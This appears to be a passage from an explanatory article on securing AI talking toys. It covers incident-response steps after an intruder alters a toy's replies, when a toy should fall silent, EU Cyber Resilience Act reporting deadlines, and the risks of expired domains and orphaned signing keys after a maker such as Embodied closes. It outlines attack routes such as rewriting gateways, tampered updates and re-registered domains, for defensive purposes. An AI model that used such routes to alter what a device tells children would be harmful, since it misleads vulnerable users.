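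The average understates the danger at busy times. If half the day's play falls between 4 pm and 7 pm, the toys speak 50,000 times an hour then, and a two-hour delay exposes 100,000 replies. An intruder who wants an audience will choose those hours, so somebody with the authority to stop the toys has to be on duty after the office closes.

### From stopping the output to restarting it

1. Stop the output. One person should be able to do this alone. If the intruder controls the backend, orders sent from it may never arrive, so a separate machine can issue each toy a signed permit to speak that lasts ten minutes. Once the maker stops issuing permits, every toy falls silent within ten minutes. The drawback is that a fault in the permit machine silences everyone too.
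2. Preserve the records. Staff disconnect the affected servers from the network but leave them running, since a restart erases what is in memory. They copy the logs, settings and live instructions to storage that no existing staff account can reach.
3. Revoke keys and sessions, starting with the accounts that can create other accounts. Changing a password often leaves existing logins open, so staff have to end those separately. They should then try the old keys to confirm that they fail, a test that would have exposed LiteLLM's uncancelled key.
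4. Restore signed software, along with approved instructions, filter rules and gateway addresses, from before the intruder first got in. If the intruder could use the signing key, the maker has to replace that key first.
5. Check what the toys said and to whom. The period to examine runs from the intruder's first entry, which may be weeks before the first complaint, until the last toy fell silent. Hashes show which replies changed but not the words, so the maker also needs the texts, encrypted and kept for perhaps 30 days. Where records are missing, staff should treat every reply as suspect.
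6. Tell users by email or telephone, because the intruder may still control the toy or the app. Parents need the actual words and the time, so that they can talk to the child about it.
7. Restart with the office toys, then with a few hundred families' toys, and with the rest after a day without unexplained mismatches. Someone who didn't do the repair should approve each stage.

The order of the first steps matters most. If staff revoke keys before they copy the records, an intruder who notices may delete the evidence. If they copy the records before they stop the output, children keep hearing the intruder. Sometimes users need a warning sooner. If a toy has told children that the berries in the garden are safe to eat, staff should warn families immediately, and every family if necessary.

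### When to stay silent

After a failed check, a toy can ask again, or the backend can switch to a second provider over a route that it can also verify. If that fails too, the toy plays a stored sentence. Recovery is harder when checks keep failing and parents start asking why the toy won't talk.

Most of those failures may well be harmless. Suppose one genuine reply in 1,000 fails the check because of a glitch, and an intruder alters one reply in 100,000. The share of failed replies that are really altered is then

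$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.001}\approx1\%.$$

Silence is still better if an altered reply does more than about a hundred times as much harm as a missing one. This condition easily holds for a talking toy, since a child who doesn't find out about the moon tonight can ask again tomorrow, and for a coding agent, which can stop before the unverified command and leave the decision to a person.

Some devices cause harm if they go silent. Blind pedestrians need a crosswalk button to work, and someone may rely on a speaker for reminders to take medicine. These devices should fall back on a fixed sound or message stored locally, such as the crossing's plain tone or a recorded reminder. The builder has to keep this essential function separate from the conversation, so that it still works when the conversation is switched off.

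An intruder who can't forge replies can still corrupt the signatures and silence all the toys. This is mainly a nuisance, but it puts pressure on staff to turn off the signature check for an evening, much as LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October. A toy maker can avoid that temptation by not building a remote switch for the check, so that disabling it would require a signed update with two approvals.

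### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products sold in the EU have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which means that there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor using the flaw. A researcher's warning, such as Thacker's to Bondu, wouldn't meet that definition by itself. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. Article 14 in the European Union's official text sets the deadlines:

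| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware, including whether the maker suspects a malicious act |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

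If the maker of Pippin, the invented rabbit, becomes aware of a severe incident at 6 pm on a Friday, the early warning is due by 6 pm on Saturday and the fuller notification by 6 pm on Monday.

The reports go through one online platform to both ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the maker takes most of its security decisions. Both receive them at the same time. If the maker has no base in the EU, the country under the Act is that of its authorised representative, or failing that its importer, distributor or users, in that order. The national team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale and gives the market surveillance authorities the information they need. In exceptional cases it may delay sharing the report.

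The maker must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the event and anything they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the maker is too slow, the national team may tell users itself.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, advises makers to wait if the platform is down and report when it returns, though they may contact their national team directly in the meantime. It also notes that the platform's reminder currently sets the deadline for the fuller notification 48 hours after the early warning. A maker that sends its warning after five hours will see a deadline at hour 53, although the law allows 72 hours.

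An intruder speaking through a toy would very probably count as a severe incident. The definition includes anything that can damage a product's ability to protect the authenticity or integrity of important functions, and speech is the main function of a talking toy. It also includes the introduction of malicious code, such as through a tampered update.

A break-in at the maker's own backend also counts, because the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 treats such a backend as part of the product. The draft compares a ready-made online service from another company to a third-party component, whose risks the maker must assess and reduce. On that reading, the Act applies at least indirectly to the gateway and the rented model. A maker that discovers a gateway rewriting its toy's answers would be wise to report it, since the altered words came from its product.

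The final guidance appeared in July 2026 and isn't binding. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it interprets "becoming aware" in line with existing EU rules on data breaches, under which a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has occurred. A maker that compares no records may therefore never become aware of an incident, and so have nothing to report. The Act's product requirements should narrow this gap from December 2027, when makers will have to test their products regularly and give users a contact point that isn't purely automated.

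The duty to report also covers products sold before December 2027, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that it continues after the maker stops supporting them. But the duty to handle vulnerabilities, which includes fixing them, lasts only for the support period, normally at least five years.

### When the maker has closed

A company that has closed can't report tampering. Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children, closed in December 2024. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied blamed a funding round that collapsed when the lead investor withdrew. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that all of Moxie's abilities needed a constant connection to the company's cloud system, and Embodied told owners that nobody could reproduce those services locally.

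Former members of its technical team then did roughly that. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered owners a program that replaces the company's servers with a computer in the home. Owners first had to install a final update before the servers shut down, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied promised no further patches and had no support staff, so it directed owners with questions to a Reddit forum. A family that made the switch now runs its own backend, and anyone who gets into that computer can control what Moxie says. A robot that missed the update stopped working, which is sad for the child but safe.

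Embodied did not tell owners in either document who would hold Moxie's web domains or the keys for signing its software. It did say that it would delete the data if the company dissolved, but that a buyer would get the data and decide how to use it under its own privacy policy. A buyer would presumably get the signing keys as well, and could then legitimately change what the robot said to a child who already trusted it.

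If the insolvent company has no buyer, its hosting provider usually switches off the servers when the bills go unpaid. The company still owns the signing keys, but copies may remain on former employees' computers. The domain name eventually expires, and anyone can register it for a few dollars. The new owner can then get a genuine TLS certificate for it, so a toy that checks only the server's certificate will accept the new owner's server as the toy maker's.

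This has come close to happening on a large scale with other software. According to *Unregistered domain vulnerability exposed more than 25,000 systems to risk*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity service, anyone could have registered one domain for as little as $10 and might have gained covert control of more than 25,000 computers running a piece of unwanted software. Global Security Mag's *A Troubling Security Trend* had earlier described a discontinued web camera whose domain for configuration updates had expired. There is no public record of a similar takeover of a talking toy, though few people are likely to be looking for one.

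From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is about to close to tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. Importers and shops that learn of a closure will have the same duty. These provisions don't require anyone to hand over domains or keys, and a company that has run out of money may not even manage to give notice.

The company therefore has to prepare while it still has money. It can pay for its domains ten years ahead and leave the root keys, split among several holders, with an outside trustee. It can also keep a signed final update ready that makes the toy stop contacting the company's servers and accept a different server only after the owner holds down a button on the toy. Once the last toys have had time to install the update, the trustee can destroy the keys. An assessor can ask to see the final update and ask for the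 trustee's name.

If a toy's maker has closed, parents can take the toy off the home Wi-Fi so that whoever registers the company's old domain can't reach it. A toy like the CloudPets unicorn would still play messages from any phone nearby, so parents also need to remove its batteries.
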